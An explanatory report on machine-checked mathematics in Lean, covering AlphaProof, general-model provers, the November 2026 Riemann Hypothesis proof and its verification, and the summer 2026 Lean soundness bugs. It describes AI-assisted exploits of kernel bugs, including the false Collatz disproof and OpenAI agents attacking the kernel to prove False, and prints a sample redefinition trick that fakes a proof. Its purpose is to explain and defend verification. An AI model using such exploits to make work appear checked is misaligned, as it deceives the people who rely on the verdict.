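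2. That divisor is the same for every large n, so ab + 1 divides aⁿ + b for every large n. Now choose n to be a multiple of k. Then aⁿ + b leaves the same remainder as 1 + b, so ab + 1 divides b + 1. This is possible only if a is 1, and by symmetry b is 1 too.

AlphaProof found the same argument after running for a few days. Lemmata points out that it worked in an odd order, first proving that a and b must be 1 if ab + 1 divides the greatest common divisor, and only then proving that ab + 1 does divide it.

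### The 2024 result and its conditions

AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including Problem 6, which only five human contestants solved. A separate DeepMind system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Two mathematicians, Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, marked the four solutions by the competition's rules and gave each full marks, for a total of 28 points out of 42. AlphaProof earned 21 of those points. A gold medal required 29 points, which 58 of the 609 contestants reached.

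Student contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours, while DeepMind's systems solved one problem within minutes and took up to three days on the others. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard said on the day of the announcement that students would also have solved more problems if they had been given three days.

People also translated the problems into Lean by hand. Lemmata reports that the team needed more than a day to express Problem 5, in which a snail has to cross a grid of hidden monsters in as few attempts as possible. A strategy for the snail is easy to describe in words, but a Lean version has to define what the snail knows after each attempt and how its next path depends on that knowledge. AlphaProof did not have to do this translation, but it did have to find the answers itself. Lean users asked about this in *IMO results from Google DeepMind*, a discussion opened by team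 member Wieser (2024), and learned that the Lean statements had not included the answers.

### Later provers and general models

In July 2025, Harmonic's prover Aristotle reached gold-medal standard at the IMO using Lean, and ByteDance's Seed Prover reached silver, according to the timeline in *About* by Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean. The next major test was the 2025 Putnam competition, a twelve-problem contest for undergraduates. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Seed-Prover 1.5 solved eleven problems and that AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent each solved all twelve. According to the Lean timeline, AxiomProver solved eight during the competition itself, so it apparently needed extra time for the other four.

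Provers have since been used on research problems. DeepMind announced in May 2026 that AlphaProof Nexus, a successor to AlphaProof, had proved nine results on questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In September, Anthropic announced a Lean formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, a proof that also has a Lean version. The timeline lists these as announcements and includes no assessment of them.

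General models can now match or beat specialized provers. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) put ordinary language models in a simple loop. The model edits a Lean file, and Lean returns errors and the remaining goals. When the model submits a proof, a separate program checks it against the original statement. If the check fails, a model summarizes what has worked so far and the loop continues until the money runs out. Unlike AlphaProof, the model does not train on the problem.

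| Test | Model in the loop | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| IMO 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 of 6 |
| PutnamBench (past Putnam problems) | GPT-5.5 | 670 of 672 |
| FATE-X (algebra at doctoral level or beyond) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 90 of 100 |
| FC100-solved (research conjectures with known solutions) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 78 of 100 |
| FormalQualBench (theorems at doctoral examination level) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 14 of 23 |

Each result comes from one run per problem, though a run could last as long as 95 hours. Moalla and colleagues regard the two missing PutnamBench problems as unsolvable. On FC100-solved, AlphaProof's published score is 50. DeepSeek V4 Flash, an inexpensive model that anyone can download, matched that score with a spending limit of under 30 cents per problem. Open problems are much harder. The system settled eight of the 236 that the researchers tried.

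As in 2024, the model did not have to translate the competition problems into Lean. The company Axiom supplied the Lean versions for IMO 2026.

### How the kernel's verdict differs from a rater's

A proof checker can judge far more answers than human raters can. If a person spent ten minutes on each of AlphaProof's 80 million training problems, the time Wen and colleagues allowed per program, judging each problem once would take about 6,700 working years. Experts who can judge research mathematics are scarcer still. *LeanMarathon* (2026) cites a DeepMind project in which experts graded 200 candidate solutions, written in ordinary language, to Erdős problems and found 13 of them (6.5 per cent) "meaningfully correct". If the solutions had been Lean proofs, the experts would have had to check only the formal statements.

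The kernel also does not assess presentation, so AlphaProof, unlike Wen and colleagues' reading model, gained nothing by being persuasive. In the discussion that Wieser opened, Floris van Doorn called AlphaProof's proofs "so incredibly ugly, it's amazing". The proof of Problem 2 begins with an induction on the number 12, but the whole argument is in the first case and the remaining step is trivial. DeepMind's Lean experts added comments so that people could follow the argument.

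But the kernel also accepts proofs that are hard to understand. AlphaProof's proof of Problem 6 repeatedly applies the given equation and works through a very long list of cases. Lemmata suspected that a reward based only on the outcome encourages such proofs, and objected that they don't help a mathematician see why the result is true. Kim Morrison, another participant in the discussion, thought an incomprehensible proof could still be valuable. Mathematicians often want to know whether a small intermediate claim is true before building on it, and a checked proof is useful for that even if nobody reads it.

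*LeanPolish* (Bourigault, 2026) indicates how much unnecessary text such proofs contain. It describes a program that automatically shortens Lean proofs and checks that they still work. One pass removed 19.7 per cent of the text from a set of competition proofs by Goedel-Prover-V2, a prover trained on whether its proofs succeed, but only 0.27 per cent from a sample of Mathlib, a library that people write and review. The reward may not explain the whole difference, since Mathlib's reviewers remove clutter before accepting a proof.

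The kernel's verdict also does not depend on whether a theorem is worth proving. It accepts any valid proof, whether of 2 + 2 = 4 or of Fermat's Last Theorem. AlphaProof practised on worthwhile problems because people had composed the originals. The kernel gives no partial credit and rejects an unfinished proof even if it contains a good idea that a human marker could reward. Hubert said the team thought AlphaProof might be close to an intermediate result worth one point on Problem 3, so they let it run for an extra day, but it got no further.

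A model can also learn the wrong lesson from correct training examples. Bourigault's program tried replacements for a proof step in a fixed order and stopped at the first that worked. She then trained a model to pick the successful replacement from those tried. The model was right every time, but so was a rule that ignored the mathematics and picked the latest candidate in the fixed order, because the successful replacement was always the last one tried. When she recorded the results for the whole list, this shortcut disappeared and a trained model chose the best replacement in 70.1 per cent of cases. The original data was flawed because it left out every replacement after the first success, even though the kernel had correctly checked all those it included.

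### Why a wrong translation can help training but ruin an answer

For example, the translator might state the claim that (a − b) + b = a in Lean for natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). Natural numbers can't be negative, so Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0. With a = 3 and b = 5, the left side is then 5 and the right side is 3, so the Lean statement is false even though the original claim is true.

Such a mistranslation does little harm during training. AlphaProof is rewarded for proving or disproving the Lean statement, and the pair 3 and 5 does disprove it, so the network can learn from the disproof. According to Lemmata, DeepMind knew that the translations were imperfect and needed only a large supply of problems in Lean. A bad translation can still waste effort. If it makes a statement trivial, the prover learns almost nothing. If it introduces contradictory assumptions, any conclusion follows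 from them, and a prover that met many such problems would mainly practice finding contradictions.

When a person wants the answer, a disproof of a mistranslated statement is worthless, because it would lead them to believe that a true claim is false. Moalla and colleagues met this problem in a collection of formal statements of research conjectures. Their system produced a short disproof of the Poincaré conjecture, which mathematicians have known to be true since the 2000s, because the Lean version lacked a hypothesis. The disproof was no evidence against the conjecture itself, but it exposed the error in the translation. AlphaProof Nexus has also caught flawed formal statements, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems*.

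The Poincaré error was easy to notice because the result was absurd. A mistranslation that makes an open question easier is more dangerous, because the prover may return a valid proof of the easier claim and nobody would have reason to suspect a mistake. Myers, who formalizes olympiad problems himself, warned that formal statements without solutions have a significant chance of containing mistakes that writing a solution would reveal. This helps explain why DeepMind translated training problems automatically but had people translate the competition problems.

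### Does the skill carry over to other work?

AlphaProof learned to choose the next step from Lean's report of what remains to be proved. An argument in English comes with no such report, and no kernel confirms that it is complete. Some of AlphaProof's strength came from this feedback rather than from the network itself. Lemmata tried Problem 2 about a dozen times on two general-purpose models from 2025, and neither solved it. Given the hint to work with ab + 1, one of them, OpenAI's o4-mini-high, wrote a valid proof in English. AlphaProof's advantage was that it could keep trying ideas until Lean accepted a proof, which it could not do without a checker.

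AlphaProof, which DeepMind prepared for olympiad problems, also solved half of the research conjectures in FC100-solved, which is some evidence that its skill extends to other formal mathematics. Other provers have adapted less well. *Evaluation of LLMs for Mathematical Formalization in Lean* (Klingner, Bladek and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 models on two sets of 50 problems. On the first set, standalone competition problems from miniF2F, two of the three specialized provers (Leanstral and the larger version of Goedel-Prover-V2) scored above average when they could revise their proofs after seeing Lean's errors. The second set came from miniCTX, where each problem depends on definitions and lemmas introduced just before it. On that set, with 32 independent attempts per problem, all three specialized provers finished more than 20 per cent behind the weakest general model.

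Klingner and colleagues suggest that the specialized provers had adapted too closely to problems like those in miniF2F. Size may also matter, since the two Goedel models are much smaller than the leading general models. A setting meant to vary the provers' answers had probably failed too. The result is still discouraging for software, because nearly every program has its own data types and functions, so a proof about it depends on unfamiliar definitions, much as in miniCTX. A high score on olympiad problems is therefore weak evidence that a prover can verify code.

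The best general models did well on both sets. With up to 32 rounds of revision, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 92 per cent of the miniF2F problems and Claude Opus 4.7 solved 86 per cent of those from miniCTX. Moalla and colleagues' results also favour general models. These results suggest that broad training in language, mathematics and code helps with Lean, but they don't establish that training on Lean helps with anything else, because it is unclear how much formal proof these models were trained on. Formal training is evidently not the only way to achieve strong informal reasoning, since an advanced version of Google's Deep Think, which writes in ordinary language, reached gold-medal standard at the IMO in 2025.

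A direct test would train one copy of a general model on Lean proofs and another copy, with equal computing power, on something else, then compare the English proofs and ordinary programs they write. Neither Klingner and colleagues nor Moalla and colleagues ran such a test. Until somebody does, a model's success in Lean is a reason to trust its checked Lean proofs, but not its unchecked work in English or Python.

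## The Riemann Hypothesis proof of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, the best-known open problem in mathematics. He had worked on it for about six weeks with Claude, Anthropic's language model. He published the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, without a paper. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), although nobody, including Alpöge, understood all of it.

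*Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, in the Hindustan Times, describes how Alpöge and Claude divided the work. Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. Stepanov used a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge found a substitute, a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end, and that his own summary of Claude's parts "might make zero sense".

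One person reading the files at ten seconds a line would need about 24 working years. Early reports put a written-out version at 250,000 pages, but that figure came from a joke, for which Alpöge apologized, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

The mathematicians who checked the files already had a procedure. On 12 November, Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, had published *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) on his blog Xena, about how to interpret such claims when a model wrote the code. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* summarizes his four questions: whether the statement is the right one, whether the files compile, whether they prove exactly that statement, and whether the proof exploits a fault in Lean. According to the timeline in Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*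 (2026), Alpöge and Claude reached their proof on 16 November, so Buzzard could not have tailored the questions to it.

### The statement

The hypothesis concerns the zeta function. For a number s greater than 1, it is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

In the eighteenth century Leonhard Euler showed that the same function is a product with one factor for each prime number:

ζ(s) = 1/(1 − 2⁻ˢ) × 1/(1 − 3⁻ˢ) × 1/(1 − 5⁻ˢ) × …

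This product connects the function to the primes. There is only one smooth way to extend the function to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part 1/2.

If the Riemann Hypothesis is true, the primes are spread very evenly. A standard formula, li(x), estimates the number of primes up to x. The hypothesis implies that, for x of at least 2,657, the estimate is wrong by less than (√x · ln x) / (8π). For x equal to a trillion, that limit is about 1.1 million. There are 37,607,912,018 primes up to a trillion, and the estimate is 38,263 too high.

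Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis, a single line of Lean named `RiemannHypothesis`. Its parts come in this order:

| Part of the statement | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `∀ (s : ℂ)` | For every complex number s, |
| `riemannZeta s = 0` | if the zeta function is zero at s, |
| `¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)` | and s is not −2, −4, −6 and so on, |
| `s ≠ 1` | and s is not 1, |
| `s.re = 1 / 2` | then the real part of s is 1/2. |

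Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so n + 1 takes the values 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the third row excludes exactly the zeros that Riemann excluded. The zeta function has no value at 1, where the sum grows without limit, but a function in Lean must return something for every input, so Mathlib gives ζ(1) a value by convention. The fourth row excludes s = 1 so that the hypothesis does not depend on that convention. In the last row, Lean reads 1/2 as one half because the real part of s is a real number. If 1/2 were a division of natural numbers, Lean would round it down to 0 and the statement would be false.

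The line states the Riemann hypothesis correctly only if `riemannZeta` is defined correctly. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that developed this theory in Mathlib, including the formal statement of the hypothesis and a proof of a classical theorem about primes by Dirichlet. A reader can check the definition without studying how it is built, because Mathlib contains proofs that the function equals the sum above wherever the real part of s exceeds 1 and that it is smooth everywhere except at 1. Only one function has both properties. According to Head Topics, MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland tried another test, examining whether the new theorem could be used to prove other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis. Such a derivation would probably fail if the formal statement were subtly wrong.

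Neither Alpöge nor Claude wrote the statement, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. A model pushed to produce a proof therefore could not make the theorem easier by changing the statement. Few programs have a specification this short, or one that specialists have agreed on for more than 150 years.

### Compiling and comparing

Sutherland published his results as they came in. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that all 175,187 files had compiled without errors by the evening of 20 November. He also confirmed that his copies of 8,322 compiled Mathlib files and 378 others they depend on matched the official ones byte for byte. An altered copy of Mathlib could have defined the zeta function differently without changing how the theorem looked.

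Compiling produces a second file, the export, which lists every definition, statement and finished proof. Dozens of people compiled the library and obtained an identical export. The technology news site Enter.co reports that a rebuild on a machine with no network connection also reproduced all 61.5 billion bytes exactly. The checkers worked from the export because it contains nothing that runs. Lean source code can include programs that run during compilation, and a malicious one might interfere with the check.

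A successful build still doesn't show which theorem the library proves. Someone could write this:

```lean
namespace Fake
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop := 2 + 2 = 4
theorem riemannHypothesis : RiemannHypothesis := rfl
end Fake
```

The second line redefines the name of the Riemann Hypothesis to mean 2 + 2 = 4, so the third line proves only that, although it looks like a proof of the hypothesis. The kernel correctly accepts the proof. A reader will notice the redefinition in four lines, but could easily miss it in 17 million.

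To rule this out, the community wrote a short file that imports only Mathlib and states the hypothesis with the proof left blank. Two independent tools, comparator and the compare mode of a checker called con-leche, then confirmed that the theorem statement and the definitions it depends on match those in Alpöge's export.

Sutherland's version of the file has five theorems. One is a form of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which extends the original hypothesis to Dirichlet L-functions. These are relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in evenly spaced sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified only the original hypothesis, but con-leche matched all five theorems.

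The comparison also shows that people had to judge only a small part of the material. The blank theorems and everything they depend on come to 51,692 declarations (definitions, statements and proofs), compared with 1,468,418 in the full export. An error in a definition in the smaller group could change what the theorems mean. The remaining declarations serve only to prove the theorems, so a sound kernel can check them without human review.

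### Several checkers and three axioms

| Checker | Material | Result by the evening of 20 November |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's own kernel | Each file separately | Accepted all 175,187 |
| nanoda | Full export | Accepted in 28 minutes |
| con-leche, newest version | Full export | Accepted in 3 minutes 15 seconds |
| lean4lean | Each file separately | Accepted all, five after a higher step limit |
| con-leche and con-ron, older versions | Full export | Declined to check |
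| Lean's own kernel | Full export | Still running |

The older versions neither accepted nor rejected the proof because they could not handle one kind of definition in it. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities listed Lean's official kernel, con-leche and con-ron among the programs that had checked the export, but Enter.co described two further runs with the official kernel as unfinished on 22 November. The difference matters little to the verdict because that kernel had already accepted every file separately.

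Using several checkers guards against an error in any one of them. A soundness bug in Lean's kernel came to light earlier in 2026, and a proof could in principle exploit another such bug. The checker nanoda is written in Rust, unlike the official kernel. *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, in Hindustan Times, points out that a bug in one version is unlikely to be in another.

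con-leche and con-ron offer a stronger guarantee. Each comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. That guarantee is relative to set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, so a contradiction in set theory would undermine it along with much else. Enter.co credits nanoda with the same guarantee, apparently by mistake, because the joint statement names only con-leche and con-ron.

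Someone could also cheat by declaring an axiom, a statement Lean accepts without proof, and even a perfect kernel would not catch this. A file could declare the Riemann Hypothesis as an axiom and then prove it in one line by citing that axiom. For this reason, the Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a checklist for people who believe they have proved something, includes a check that the proof uses only Lean's standard axioms.

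Sutherland found that Alpöge's five theorems depend on three axioms, all standard. The first, `propext`, makes two statements equal if each implies the other. The second, `Classical.choice`, picks an element from any nonempty collection. The third, `Quot.sound`, makes equivalent objects equal once they are grouped together, as when 1/2 and 2/4 become the same fraction.

Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and published the files with instructions for repeating the checks. Anyone with a 64-thread machine and 50 gigabytes of memory can run con-leche on the export in under four minutes. *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (Techno-Science, 2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors. Such repetition matters here because a sceptic could object that Claude was helping to check its own work, and Anthropic's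 listing on the Nasdaq that week gave outsiders another reason for caution. Repeated checks are better evidence than one person's assurance, and they make a mistake in the mechanical part of the verification very unlikely.

### OpenAI's manuscripts

OpenAI had made its own large mathematical claims that autumn, and only some came with formal proofs. In September it announced that its agents had resolved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The equations describe how fluids move, and the open question was whether a smooth flow can break down in finite time, for instance by reaching infinite speed at some point. OpenAI's agents addressed the case in which a smooth outside force pushes the fluid. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted papers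 on forced fluid equations the same day, and a dispute over credit followed.

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) lists the forced Navier–Stokes breakdown among theorems that have formal proofs. That theorem does not settle whether a flow can break down without an outside force.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with results from many areas of mathematics. In his essay *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes that the company listed itself as the only author and said its models had spent an average of three hours on each result. By Buzzard's count, about 45 per cent of the papers came with some Lean code, which leaves roughly 400 without any. OpenAI warned that results it had not formalized could contain errors, according to The Next Web's report, *OpenAI publishes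 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*.

By 12 November, three papers had been removed from OpenAI's collection because of a sign error. None of the three had Lean code. A wrong sign is easy to overlook in a long calculation, but Lean's kernel would have rejected the step. Three in 400 is a low rate, though nobody has refereed the whole collection.

Lean code alone does not establish that the other papers are correct, either. Buzzard's post treats Lean code written by a model as an important signal that needs testing, and he noted that in many cases, including OpenAI's release, nobody had yet tested it systematically. The first of his questions is also harder to answer for those papers. Mathlib already had a vetted statement of the Riemann Hypothesis, but a new result in an obscure area often needs new definitions, and a specialist has to compare each one with the paper.

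Two of OpenAI's manuscripts concern the zeta function itself. *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* (kwnorton, 2026) explains that one claims the function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, and the other claims the same for 11/12. Both claims are much weaker than Riemann's conjecture. Alexander Dunn, a mathematician at Georgia Tech whose earlier techniques contributed to the work, said on 22 October that he believed the 11/12 manuscript was correct, though he and others were still reviewing it. Alpöge's theorem implies both claims, because a zero with real part 1/2 is below both bounds, but either manuscript could still have reached its true conclusion through an invalid argument.

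In August, Anthropic had a smaller zeta result both read by people and checked by machine, whereas the Riemann proof three months later had only the machine check. Claude wrote up the August findings and recommended that a human number theorist validate them. Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman then studied the argument while Claude and another employee produced a Lean version, which passed comparator.

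### When expert referees could not be sure

Human refereeing had reached its limits well before language models. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which states that no arrangement of equal spheres fills more space than the way greengrocers stack oranges. Xataka recounts that twelve referees for the *Annals of Mathematics* worked on the proof for four years and said they were 99 per cent certain it was right. In January 2003 Hales announced Flyspeck, a project to remove the remaining doubt by having a computer check every step. The project finished in August 2014.

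Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, asked for a formal check for a different reason. In 2020 he challenged Lean users to verify a theorem he had proved with Dustin Clausen, because he was not entirely sure of it. Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* explains that nobody else knew the field well enough to confirm his reasoning. Lean users completed the check in June 2021, as Quanta Magazine reported in *Proof Assistant Makes Jump to Big-League Math* (2021), and the argument held.

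Mathematicians accept even celebrated results partly on trust. Buzzard told a conference in 2019 that no human, alive or dead, knew every detail of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In slides that Vice quotes in *Number Theorist Fears All Published Math Is Wrong*, he argued that mathematicians accepted the proof because senior figures in the field had approved it. A paper may cite twenty others, one of them a thousand pages long, and most readers assume that somebody has checked it.

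In September 2026 Claude supplied the formal check that the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had lacked. The Next Web reports in *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* that dozens of Claude agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean in eleven days. Buzzard, who had a five-year grant to formalize the theorem, compiled the code and ran the checks himself. He also said that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result.

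His remark makes sense because mathematicians already knew the argument. The proofs by Hales and Scholze and the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had all been written down, so other people could learn from the ideas even while some steps remained in doubt. Formal checking made these results more certain. Mathematicians are now certain that the Riemann Hypothesis is true, but they do not yet have an explanation of why.

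### Is a correct proof enough if nobody understands it?

Some uses of a theorem require only that it be true. Ken Ono, a mathematician at the University of Virginia and a founding member of the company Axiom, has estimated that hundreds or even thousands of papers assume the Riemann Hypothesis. Others assume the generalized version, as does a method Gary Miller proposed in the 1970s for deciding whether a number n is prime. The method runs a short calculation for each whole number from 2 up to 2(ln n)², or about 106,000 calculations for a 100-digit number. Eric Bach proved in 1990 that the method with this limit never gives a wrong answer if the hypothesis holds for Dirichlet L-functions. A formal proof removes that condition even if nobody can follow it. The practical gain here is modest, since another efficient primality test has had an unconditional proof since 2002.

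For about a year and a half before Alpöge's announcement, interviewers had been asking mathematicians how they would feel about a proof like this one, verified by Lean but impossible for any human to understand. Head Topics' *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ* summarizes their answers. Jordan Ellenberg of the University of Wisconsin–Madison said that an unreadable Lean proof of 20 billion tokens would not, for him, be a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers said that he does mathematics because he wants to understand. He argued that rigorous proof is necessary because intuition can be wrong, but that using a proof to check one's understanding isn't the same as understanding. Given a very long machine proof, he would ask how the machine had done it.

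According to IBTimes Australia, the Oxford mathematician and Fields medallist James Maynard was "super excited" to see a solution. He was less pleased that AI had produced it, which he called "slightly unsatisfying", and he noted that nobody fully understood the argument. A group called the Association for Human Mathematics issued a statement, described by Enter.co, objecting to presenting work of this kind as an advance in the discipline. Other researchers dismissed the protest as a profession defending its own interests.

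The objection is strongest where a proof is supposed to supply methods. Mathematicians have only a partial dictionary for translating between some branches of their subject. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thinks a correct proof would complete it if people also understood the argument, IBTimes Australia reports in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. Checking a proof with a kernel doesn't provide that dictionary. But the objection is a poor reason to doubt that the theorem is true, and Ellenberg and Kontorovich's remarks are more about what mathematicians want from a proof than about whether the checks are reliable.

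Friedman believes claims that Lean has verified, but in Proofs and Prompts he calls this basically an appeal to authority, because he has not convinced himself by studying the argument. Most people who accept the Riemann proof are in the same position, as were most people who accepted Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean's authority is easier to test than a senior colleague's, because retracing a colleague's judgement may take a mathematician years, while someone who doubts the kernel's result can run a different checker that afternoon. A second check would still not show Friedman why the theorem is true.

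Mathematicians may come to understand the proof later. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called the formal proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" and added that no human understands it yet. In his earlier interview he had said that people might fail to understand a proof because it is badly explained or because it is too complicated to read in a lifetime. He expected many mathematicians to work on a badly explained proof, with help from AI. He thought a proof too long to read would make mathematicians more confident in something they already strongly believed, but would otherwise change their working lives very little. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's designer, expected that researchers could divide such a proof into parts and study them separately. Terence Tao offered a less encouraging precedent, the theorem that four colours are enough for any flat map. Computers proved it by checking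 a huge number of cases, and mathematicians still lack a conceptually clear explanation.

Adam Brown of Google DeepMind hoped that AI would become better than people at explaining proofs as well as finding them. Explanations in English would bring back the difficulty that Wen and colleagues measured in their human raters, because no kernel can confirm that a fluent explanation matches the argument in the Lean files. But if an explanation depends on an intermediate claim, readers can at least look for that claim among the library's verified theorems.

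By early December people were trying to turn the code into shorter explanations. The Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award Alpöge the prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, called the proof "an announcement of historic significance" but said "the rules of the prize were drawn up in a pre-AI era". Head Topics' *クレイ数学研究所、リーマン予想の解決を認め進行中問題へ移行* reports that the institute had moved the hypothesis from its list of unsolved problems to a list of active ones, but it credits the wrong mathematician with the proof and is not a strong source. The rules require that a proof be published in a qualifying outlet, that at least two years pass, and that mathematicians generally accept it. Even if a journal had published a paper that month, the institute could not have considered an award before December 2028.

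## The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture: how far a proof checker can be trusted

Four months before the Riemann announcement, Lean accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. Ramana Kumar, a computer scientist, produced it with help from AI and published it on 25 July 2026. A version of the independent checker nanoda also accepted it. The two checkers had unrelated bugs, and the disproof depended on both.

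The Collatz conjecture is that you will eventually reach 1 from any positive whole number if you keep halving the number when it is even and multiplying it by 3 and adding 1 when it is odd. Starting from 7, the sequence is 7, 22, 11, 34, 17, 52, 26, 13, 40, 20, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Nobody has found an exception or proved that there are none.

skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, a post on the forum Tildes, quotes at length from the analysis that Lean's designer, Leonardo de Moura, published on 1 August. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's file to a short proof of False and reported it. Lean's developers posted a repair an hour later and released a corrected version the same day. Jeremy Chen had already reported the fault in nanoda, whose developer repaired it about a week before Gopinathan's report, so the disproof passed only an out-of-date copy. A third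 checker, lean4lean, had the same fault as Lean's kernel because its author had carried over that part of the kernel's design.

Kumar thought the timing of the two discoveries was a coincidence, but he could not rule out that the model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the repair, suggested that models had recently become strong enough to find faults of this kind.

The false disproof was bound to attract scrutiny because the Collatz conjecture is so famous, but a false proof that some function handles leap years correctly would have looked like thousands of true proofs.

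### Eight faults in a month

The Lean Language Reference's release notes from 22 July to 21 August describe eight confirmed soundness faults, including the one behind the Collatz file. *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) describes the first, *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) describes the Collatz fault and its repair, and *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) and *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) describe three more each. The table shows whether outside checks would have caught each fault. Comparator is the tool that matches an exported proof against a separately held statement.

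| Release note | New faults | How outside checks fared |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July | 1 | Comparator unaffected |
| 28 July | 1 | Comparator fooled; current nanoda not fooled |
| 10 August | 3 | Comparator unaffected by two, vulnerable to one |
| 21 August | 3 | nanoda unaffected by two, fooled by one |

One of the August faults was in the way Lean manages memory. According to the same release note, Lean requires a newer version of GMP, an outside library for arithmetic with very large numbers, because older versions could make Lean accept wrong results. Both problems were in the trusted base, though neither was in the rules of logic that the kernel applies.

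People working with AI found at least five soundness faults in Lean during 2026. Patrick Hulin found July's first fault with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and Kumar's file exposed the second. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) counts three more that OpenAI reported after AI systems deliberately attacked the kernel. An OpenAI agent used one of those three to produce two different proofs of False.

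Bugs had usually been found much less often in Coq, a comparable system now called Rocq. *Correct and Complete Type Checking and Certified Erasure for Coq, in Coq* reports an average of one critical bug a year. The bugs it counts may differ in severity from Lean's. Still, so many bugs were probably found in Lean so close together more because the search suddenly improved than because the code suddenly got worse.

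### How small a kernel can be

The first defence is to have little code that could be wrong. HOL Light, a proof assistant with a simpler logic than Lean's, has a kernel of about 400 lines, according to *FASiM* (2020). Lean's main kernel is about twenty times as long. Thomas Hales's project to verify the Kepler conjecture relied on HOL Light, and *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2015) reports that experts consider HOL Light extremely unlikely to produce a false theorem.

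Lean's kernel is larger partly because it does more. *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes optional extensions that let the kernel calculate directly with numbers and text, which saves time. When a user defines a new kind of data, such as a list or a tree, the kernel also checks the definition and generates the rules for reasoning about it. Several of the summer's faults were in this code. HOL Light constructs new kinds of data outside its kernel from more basic rules, so a mistake in the construction makes a proof fail and cannot make a false one pass.

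Small kernels have not eliminated soundness bugs. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a blog post about the Collatz file, points out that people have found them in Isabelle and many other proof assistants as well.

### Checking the export against a separate statement

The November checks of the Riemann proof used an export, which contains no executable code. Exploiting the fault that Hulin found required a hostile program running in the same process as the kernel, and such a program also has cruder ways to interfere. Checking the export separately keeps that program out of the checker's process. This was enough to protect against three of the five confirmed faults that Lean had repaired by 10 August. The other two could still be exploited through an export, so catching them required a different checker.

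The Riemann checks also compared the theorem with a statement kept separately, which exposes redefinitions that no kernel would reject. Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, showed a two-line file whose theorem appears to be 1 + 0 = 0. The official tools of the time reported no error, because the file had changed the meaning of a symbol.

### Two checkers that miss the same proof

Suppose that each of two checkers accepts 1 per cent of the bad proofs it receives. If their errors are independent, both accept a given bad proof with probability 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01 per cent. If the errors have correlation ρ, the probability is

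P(both accept) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

With p = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1, the probability of a joint failure is 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.0099 = 0.00109, or about 0.11 per cent. Most people would call this correlation weak, but it makes a joint failure about eleven times as likely as it would be if the failures were independent.

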